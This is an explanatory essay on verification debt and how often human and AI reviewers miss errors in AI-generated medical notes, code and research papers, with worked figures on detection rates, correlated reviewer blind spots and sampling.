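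Links from sentences in a text to its sources do not reveal what the text omits. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the source and mark what the text does not mention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool designed to show readers omissions as well as unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony. Checking for omissions is feasible for a summary because its source is one document. A legal brief could have left out any relevant decision, so checking it against a single document would not be enough.

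### Verification debt in research papers

Checking a research paper takes the same six steps, but readers often have less reason to carry them out. A lawyer gains by finding a fake case in an opponent's brief, while a scientist who wants to use a paper's result gains little by checking all forty of its references and will often assume that the author did.

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking that someone still has to do before a claim is fit to rely on. An unchecked idea creates this debt once someone builds on it, but not while everyone treats it as a guess.

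Suppose a doctoral student asks an AI system what temperature a protein can survive. The system answers 60°C and cites a paper. The student designs an experiment around that number without reading the paper, although reading the cited passage might have taken ten minutes. If the number is wrong, the student may have to discard the experiment and everything inferred from it, and the mistake gets harder to trace as the project goes on.

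Unlike a borrower, who is supposed to repay a debt, the student can publish the paper and leave the checking to others. If three reviewers and forty readers each spend ten minutes checking the reference, they spend more than seven hours in total on work the student could have done once. If nobody checks it, later papers may repeat the number and cite the student. The number will then seem to have several independent sources, although they all lead back to a passage that nobody read.

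Liu and colleagues note that when people file unchecked citations in court, the work of checking them also passes to others, in this case opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. But a court can make the person responsible pay. Vaquill found that the median sum in US entries involving a lawyer was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, counting legal fees as well as penalties. Readers of a scientific paper have no comparable way to be compensated for checking it.

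Some scientific institutions refuse unchecked work. Ma reports that in October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review before it would accept them, because AI had made them so easy to write. This saves arXiv's moderators time, but journal and conference reviewers still have to check the articles, and some of those reviewers now use AI to write their reviews.

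Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that authors deal with the debt earlier. Their map of a research project shows what each claim depends on, like Ma's proposed blueprint for papers, and also records who has checked each claim. Before an important decision, somebody must check the claims it depends on or explicitly accept the risk. The student could leave dozens of AI suggestions unchecked while exploring ideas, but would have to read the source for 60°C before starting the experiment. An AI system could draft the map, but a person would have to confirm it. The method would probably save the most work in long projects, where one wrong number can affect many later results. It might not be worth the trouble for a short paper with few sources.

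## How often human reviewers miss errors

A check's detection rate is the share of errors it catches. Researchers cannot calculate it from records of ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. They therefore plant errors in some outputs, mix these with correct ones, let reviewers work as usual, and count the planted errors caught and the false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a planted error. A reviewer flags 25 drafts, of which 14 contain one. The detection rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, and the false alarm rate is 11 out of 80, or about 14 percent. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, since one who flagged every draft would catch every error.

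In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to grade radiology reports, four radiologists looked for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 errors on average. If all of those were planted, they caught between 60 and 84 percent. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, which suggests that false alarms can be rare. Finding errors was their whole task, so a doctor who is trying to answer a patient may catch fewer.

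### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Many health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such drafts to review and edit, including four with a serious error. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor fixed all four (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

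Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five doctors noticed what it had left out.

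Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would count these doctors as careful. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

Review lowered the share of drafts with a serious error from 22 percent to about 15 percent. Real drafts contain fewer errors. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7 percent of an older system's drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, nearly 5 percent would still be unsafe after review. Biro and colleagues suspect that reviewers become less vigilant when most drafts are fine, so doctors might miss more than two-thirds. They might also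 miss fewer, if they take more care over a real patient than a fictitious one. The result of a test with only four errors also depends heavily on which four the researchers chose.

Doctors did better in two other studies. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented detail in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5 percent of an AI system's responses. The cardiologists usually caught these details, and made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it. But because they reported the 6.5 percent themselves, it leaves out any they failed to notice.

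### Doctors given wrong advice

Other experiments test whether wrong advice changes a doctor's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

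| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Real products probably make fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, so these figures show how strongly radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often they would misread a mammogram at work.

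Training people to evaluate AI output does not stop them from missing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after statistical adjustment. This average covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those three were about 28 points lower.

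The other doctors in that trial received correct advice, which may have helped them and so account for some of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the effects of correct and wrong AI advice separately, in a study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

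Whether AI advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and who receives it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

### AI-written visit notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft a note for the patient's record, and the doctor then reviews and signs the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. Two AI reviewers tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of the notes, 31.3 percent contained at least one error upheld in this way. Two clinicians who checked samples of these errors agreed with 32 of 33. Some notes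 of telephone calls described a physical examination.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers gave one AI reviewer lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in a sample contained an error, depending on the standard. Detection rates also depend on the standard, because a doctor who deliberately leaves out a trivial detail has "missed" an error only under the strictest standard of completeness.

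*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that the doctors found omissions in 18 percent of the evaluated notes and invented content in 11.5 percent. In 5.3 percent, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If the evaluated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error. These figures include only errors that the doctors noticed in their own notes.

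*From authoring to editing* notes that published studies of AI scribes measure time and workload but not whether doctors catch the scribes' errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made with older speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors may be easier to catch, though, because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while an examination invented by an AI scribe reads like a real one.

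Evidence from other AI-written medical text is less encouraging. *CARE* (2026) reports a small study in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources and found only 50.4 percent of the important omissions, even though they had been told to look for them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited AI-written and human-written summaries of hospital stays. Senior doctors judged that the edited AI summaries still contained slightly more invented or garbled content, most of it minor.

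The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are especially hard to spot. *For the record* suggests they are, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes. A complete check would take far longer, because the doctor would have to replay each consultation.

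### What reviewers write about AI code

Studies of code review mostly count reviews and comments, which measure how much attention a change got but not how many errors the reviewers missed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. Much of this high rate is due to which projects use AI agents. Within the same projects, 29 percent of AI-written pull requests and 35 percent of human-written ones went unreviewed. About 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones had at least one human reviewer.

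The content of the comments differs more. In those projects, 26 percent of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting fault, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include remarks like "thanks", and a person may read the code carefully before instructing an agent, so the gap in scrutiny could be larger or smaller than the gap in comments.

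*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024, before coding agents were common, and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. The share of those other changes that a person reviewed stayed at about 80 percent.

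Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. If the amount of code under review grew equally fast, people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved, or that AI reviewers had already caught the obvious faults. An experiment with planted bugs could distinguish these explanations.

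### Why reviewers miss errors

Of the possible causes, automation bias has the strongest experimental support. Psychologists first described it among pilots, who accepted automated recommendations and disregarded evidence against them. In the study of 223 health professionals, people who received bad advice made mistakes on decisions they got right on their own, so ignorance is not the whole explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. Reviewers are therefore most likely to trust an AI system when its output is hardest to check independently.

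Reviewers may miss more errors when the writing or code is fluent. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a reviewer can often spot a colleague's mistake by thinking about the problem differently, whereas AI systems write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis adds that programmers who write code themselves quickly find out if they don't understand the system, because they get stuck. Someone who approves an AI-written change that has passed its tests may never find out. It is plausible that fluency hides errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that directly tested whether it makes people accept wrong answers. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of a text.

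Reviewers give each item less attention when they have more to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that AI at a New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 percent that staff never answered. The 75 staff members in the study used 19.4 percent of the drafts, but the rest still added to their reading. Higher volume may also explain the rise in silent approvals at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

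The effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of volume, because busy reviewers usually have more to read and less time for each item. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had the same time limit, which averaged 12.5 minutes per case, so the trial did not test the effect of more time. The junior doctors who edited hospital summaries were also short of time, but that study had no unhurried group for comparison.

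Reviewers may also lose the skills that checking requires, or never acquire them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have. But among the radiologists reading mammograms, the least experienced were less than half as likely as the most experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, so reviewers might miss more errors if fewer people gain experience.

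### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, a strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

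Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

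A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have spent longer than that on each target, because many people can work at once and they may have examined some targets long before the war. But if they spent only 86 seconds on each, the final human decision may have been a formality.

The allegations also point to different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, a careful reviewer could have checked the target against the file, found that they matched, and approved the strike. If somebody ignored a warning, someone had already caught the error, but that did not stop the strike. Only over-reliance on AI would be automation bias. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these failures happened, or whether several did.

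### Remedies

Warnings about particular answers have some experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the wrong advice did as much damage as in the earlier trial, the warnings undid roughly half of it. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. A warning system built from AI models will also sometimes give a wrong answer a green light.

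Making evidence easier to find can also help. The *CARE* study tested software that marks possible omissions and invented content in AI summaries. The share of omissions identified rose from 50.4 to 79.0 percent, while reading time fell slightly, from 8.4 to 8.0 seconds per source sentence, or from about 28 to 27 minutes for a 200-sentence record. The 79 percent includes omissions that only the software marked, so it partly measures the software's performance. All three clinicians in the study found more omissions themselves when they used the software, but three people are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

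Making evidence easier to find does not necessarily save reviewers time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a system that puts each passage of an AI-written report next to the chart it relies on. Doctors found the information easily, but their total review time did not fall, because they were responsible for the report and still checked all of it. Shorter drafts may save more time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes a researcher whose physician colleagues estimate that AI drafts save about 25 percent of their time on short messages. The AI's explanations are a less dependable aid to reviewers, since they sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

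Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Wrong advice made the 223 health professionals less accurate than no advice, and this step should at least preserve an answer that the AI has not influenced, though reviewers would still have to stand by it when the AI disagreed. The method suits short decisions, such as rating a mammogram. For a long report, the reviewer would have to do most of the work by hand first, so the AI would save little effort.

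An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting some in its own work, provided it removes any they miss before anyone relies on the work. If reviewers catch about 70 percent of errors, it takes around 80 planted errors to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Biro and colleagues' simulation cannot show whether it does, because it used planted errors only to measure how often doctors missed them.

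Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they have approved. Their comprehension audits are designed for companies that build advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the team responsible at short notice for perhaps 90 minutes, and the team could not use AI to answer. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve review even of work that the auditors never pick.

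Nobody has yet tried these audits at such a company. If teams do not understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The audits only test understanding, and a team that can explain every part of its code may still have overlooked a bug.

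## Using AI to check AI

Human reviewers are slow and miss many errors, so organisations increasingly use AI to review what other AI systems produce. At the software company that tried to double its output, AI came to review most pull requests. An AI review is usually cheap, but it helps only if it catches errors that other checks miss and doesn't raise so many false alarms that people overlook those errors.

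### From rereading to outside review

Having a model reread its own work is the least independent check. It can catch slips, such as a figure copied from the wrong row, because the model may read the row correctly the second time. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding. If the model took "date" to mean the date of payment when it wrote the shop's invoice code, it will probably miss the error when it rereads the code.

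A second model is more likely to notice errors than the model that made them, especially if another company trained it. A fresh copy of the same model has not seen the first copy's reasoning, but it has the same knowledge and habits. A model might also favor work by models from the same company. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow version of this concern in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether AI-written reviews of scientific papers had identified known errors. On average, the models gave no extra credit to reviews by their own company's models, but they could still miss the same errors as those models.

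A team can also have several models review the same output separately and then combine their findings. Suppose two models make independent mistakes, and each catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of good outputs. If the team acts on every flag, it will catch 91 percent of errors but also rework 19 percent of good outputs. Acting only when both models flag an output reduces that rework to 1 percent, but catches only 49 percent of errors.

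The most independent arrangement has AI gather evidence and a person judge it. For example, the AI could find each paper that a draft cites and show the relevant passage next to the claim. The person then relies on the AI to choose the evidence but not to judge it, and the AI can choose badly. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer called Skepthical that retrieves cited papers and compares them with the claims. Its citation check missed errors mainly because it had never selected the claims for checking. A person who looked only at the claims it selected would have missed those errors too.

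### When reviewers share blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, together they miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) when their misses are independent, but 30 percent when they miss the same errors.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

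m² + r × m(1 − m)

For reviewers who each miss 30 percent, this gives:

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors that different AI reviewers caught in astrophysics papers. At those levels, a second reviewer is useful but adds less than it would if the reviewers were independent.

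Two weak reviewers can together miss many errors even if their misses are barely correlated. Skepthical and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a correlation of only about 0.04 on both numerical errors and citation errors. Skepthical caught 80 percent of the numerical errors and Claude Code, with detailed instructions, caught 91 percent, so together they would catch about 98 percent. But Skepthical caught only 47 percent of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 27 percent, so together they would still miss about 40 percent.

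### Errors planted in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see how many of them AI reviewers would catch. The first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything. Litvak made the test harder by deleting important text as well as inserting mistakes. One deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

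The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

The systems still missed some of the same errors. If the eleven in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have got past all of them. In fact, seven out of 100 did, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this, but did not give the papers to human reviewers for comparison.

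Litvak also did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Many of these did not match a planted error, and may be false alarms or may point out real flaws that were already there. If a person needs two minutes to judge each comment, one paper takes an hour and 40 minutes. At that rate, judging all 3,641 comments from the eleven systems would take about 12 hours per paper if no one removed the duplicates first.

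That time costs far more than most of the reviews. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, while Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, cost about $50 and caught 57 errors. Adding Refine.ink to the best single model caught more additional errors than adding any other system. But the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and Refine.ink and Reviewer3 added only two more.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies to measure false alarms. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or the general text, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Of the 12 systems, Skepthical did best in astrophysics, catching 71 percent of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning, catching 81 percent. Two small models that other teams had trained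 for reviewing caught less than 3 percent in either field.

For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the comments on clean copies were clearly wrong. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 percent were wrong in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. A panel of AI models made many of these judgements. For a single paper, one of the researchers checked the panel's decisions about which planted errors a review had caught, and agreed with 96 percent of them. Nobody similarly checked its decisions about false alarms.

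Claude Code caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when a one-sentence prompt asked it for a referee report. With detailed instructions it caught 61 percent, and the estimated cost rose from $0.33 to $1.73 per paper. It wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations under the detailed instructions and none under the short prompt. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical's design forces it to retrieve them, which probably helps explain its lead on citation errors in astrophysics. A buyer who knows only which model a reviewing tool uses therefore knows little about how many errors it will catch.

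The two studies test different abilities. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reviewer could point to in the text, and excluded problems such as missing controls. Litvak's hardest errors involved material that had been removed from the text. A system that does well on the first test may still be bad at noticing what a paper leaves out. Neither study shows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a system that catches 70 percent of planted errors may catch a higher or lower share of natural ones.

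### How developers respond to AI code reviews

Researchers have more evidence on how developers respond to AI code review comments than on how many bugs AI reviewers miss. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI agents on open-source Python projects. Developers or other participants marked 72.9 percent of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 54.8 percent of OpenAI Codex's. An earlier study cited in the paper found that 60 to 70 percent of AI comments remained unresolved.

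"Resolved" is only a rough measure of whether a comment was useful. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, or fix the problem and forget to mark it. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67, the developer explained that the AI was wrong.

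The figures are also a poor way to rank the three agents, because the agents comment on different things. About 88 percent of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned faults in what the code does. Only 18 percent of Copilot's did, and many of the rest concerned documentation or other ways to write the code. Developers were most likely to act on comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, but those comments don't necessarily address the most important faults.

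In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of its Code Review tool's findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests at Anthropic that got a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 percent. The tool's true error rate may be higher than 1 percent, since engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect.

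Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams with a lot at stake should use two tools of different kinds, because running four copies of one model costs more but still amounts to a single reviewer.

The small overlap Osmani describes suggests that each tool missed most of what the others looked for, or that many of the flags were not real bugs. If two independent tools each caught 70 percent of all bugs, both would have caught more than half of the bugs found by either. Specialisation could explain part of the small overlap, but nobody can tell how much without a list of the actual bugs.

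Price is rarely the obstacle to adding a second tool. In the experiment described earlier, having Anthropic's Opus model review a simple code fix cost about nine cents. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, spending two minutes on a false alarm costs $3.33, as much as about 37 such reviews.

### Agents reviewing their own code

Many firms use the less independent arrangements. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. It found that 47 percent of respondents' organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45 percent of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* and notes that CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit sells AI code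 review, so it benefits if firms worry about their review capacity.

In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging it, and 74 percent said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. So the 47 percent figure does not mean that nearly half of firms have stopped reading AI code. At many of these firms, the agent's review adds to human review. But the human review may be shallow. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones, and 58 percent said they understood the intent but not every detail.

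Few firms could tell from their own records whether using AI to check AI works. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, while 30 percent said their organisations track how much AI they use.

### Judging research without an answer key

Once someone finds a bug or a wrong citation, others can confirm it. It is harder to settle whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, and reviewers have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of judgement about AI safety research.

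Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed only about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The final test used only 92 pairs of proposals in which the researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in an estimated 77 percent of these pairs.

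The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Most other models scored near chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at other tasks.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers could talk to each other and change their minds, while each model had only the proposals. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the online forum LessWrong that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues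 found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

The models' weak results fit Wei's prediction that AI will improve most at tasks whose answers are easy to score. For now, it is much safer to use an AI reviewer to check a study's calculations than to decide whether the study was worth doing.

### Does AI checking remove the human bottleneck?

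Some engineers think AI review can replace most human reading. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, releases about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans for the AI agents and uses an automated gate to check their work. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. AI reviewers also have an advantage over people late in the day, because they check the thirtieth change as thoroughly as the first.

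Others think that AI review moves the bottleneck, because someone still has to judge the AI's comments, decide whether the change was worth making, and answer for the result. Osmani, who uses AI reviewers heavily, adds that they examine the code that exists and rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Litvak's seven missed omissions fit this concern, though they come from psychology papers. The industry analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that AI can help review code, but the agent that wrote the code should not be the final check.

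Both sides can be right, because AI review saves time only if people stop reading the code it passes. The team of ten in the earlier budget needed 60 hours a week to read its 102 pull requests carefully. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves three comments on each pull request, and judging a comment takes two minutes. The team would need about ten hours a week to judge the comments alone, and about 70 if it also read all the code.

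Stopping human review may be reasonable. Suppose one change in ten contains a consequential error, so the team receives about ten faulty changes a week. A careful reviewer who catches 60 percent of them misses four, and an AI reviewer that catches 70 percent misses three. At these invented rates, the AI alone catches more faulty changes than the person alone and saves 50 hours. Using both would miss only about one a week if their misses were independent, or about two if the correlation between their misses were 0.4.

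The average doesn't show how serious the misses are, though. If the AI's three misses are spelling mistakes on an internal page, the team can ignore them. If one of them lets customers see each other's invoices, saving 50 hours may not be worth it. A firm that wants to drop human reading therefore needs to know which errors its AI reviewer misses as well as how many. It can find out by planting errors in its own code, including missing requirements. For a solo developer with no users, a few misses may be less trouble than running the test. A payments company has much more to lose, and will probably still need people to read the changes that handle money, even if AI reviews them first.

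## Choosing which outputs to check

The team of ten in the earlier budget would need 60 hours a week to read all of its code changes carefully. With only 30 hours, it has to leave some unread. It can pick changes to read at random, read those to which the AI system assigns the lowest confidence, or use a separate score that estimates how risky each change is. It can also limit how many changes it produces.

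### Random samples

Checking a random sample of a tool's outputs can show roughly how often it makes mistakes. If a share p of its outputs contain an error, each randomly chosen output has a 1 − p chance of being error-free, and the chance that all n outputs in a sample are error-free is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A reviewer who finds no errors can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

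(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Finding no errors in 300 checks supports an error rate below 1 percent, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1 percent. At five minutes per check, 300 checks take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250.

Finding no errors in 300 checks supports an error rate below 1 percent only if the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors needs about 430 clean checks to support the same conclusion. A reviewer who finds one error in 300 checks can only conclude that the rate is below about 1.6 percent.

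A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, a sample of 300 has only a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends a sample large enough to limit both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one. For example, a reviewer could check about 1,950 outputs and accept the tool if no more than 12 contain errors. A tool with a 0.5 percent error rate would pass about 80 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent rate about 5 percent of the time. The checks would take about 160 hours.

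Sampling does little to remove errors. If 1 percent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 or so will reach users.

Random sampling also usually misses rare, expensive errors. If one output in 100,000 contains an error that costs $10 million, the average loss is $100 per output, but a sample of 300 has a 99.7 percent chance of containing no such error. Showing that the error is rarer than one in 100,000 would require checking 300,000 outputs without finding one, which would take more than 12 years of full-time work. It is better to check every output that could cause a loss that large, such as every change to the code that handles payments.

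A clean sample is evidence only about the model and the kind of work it came from. If the supplier updates the model, the error rate may rise or fall, and the old sample can't show which. With monthly updates, a firm would need 25 hours of new checks a month to keep supporting the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent.

### The tool's stated confidence

A reviewer can also ask the tool for a confidence rating on each output and check the lowest-rated ones first. In the study of financial documents described earlier, Ahuja measured how much work this saves. Each model did each task in three set-ups, giving 72 configurations, and Ahuja scored 5,093 elements of their output, such as a single fee or a client's regulatory category.

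In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In another, it also had to cite a passage for each element, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document did not support an answer. In the most elaborate, it did all this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it.

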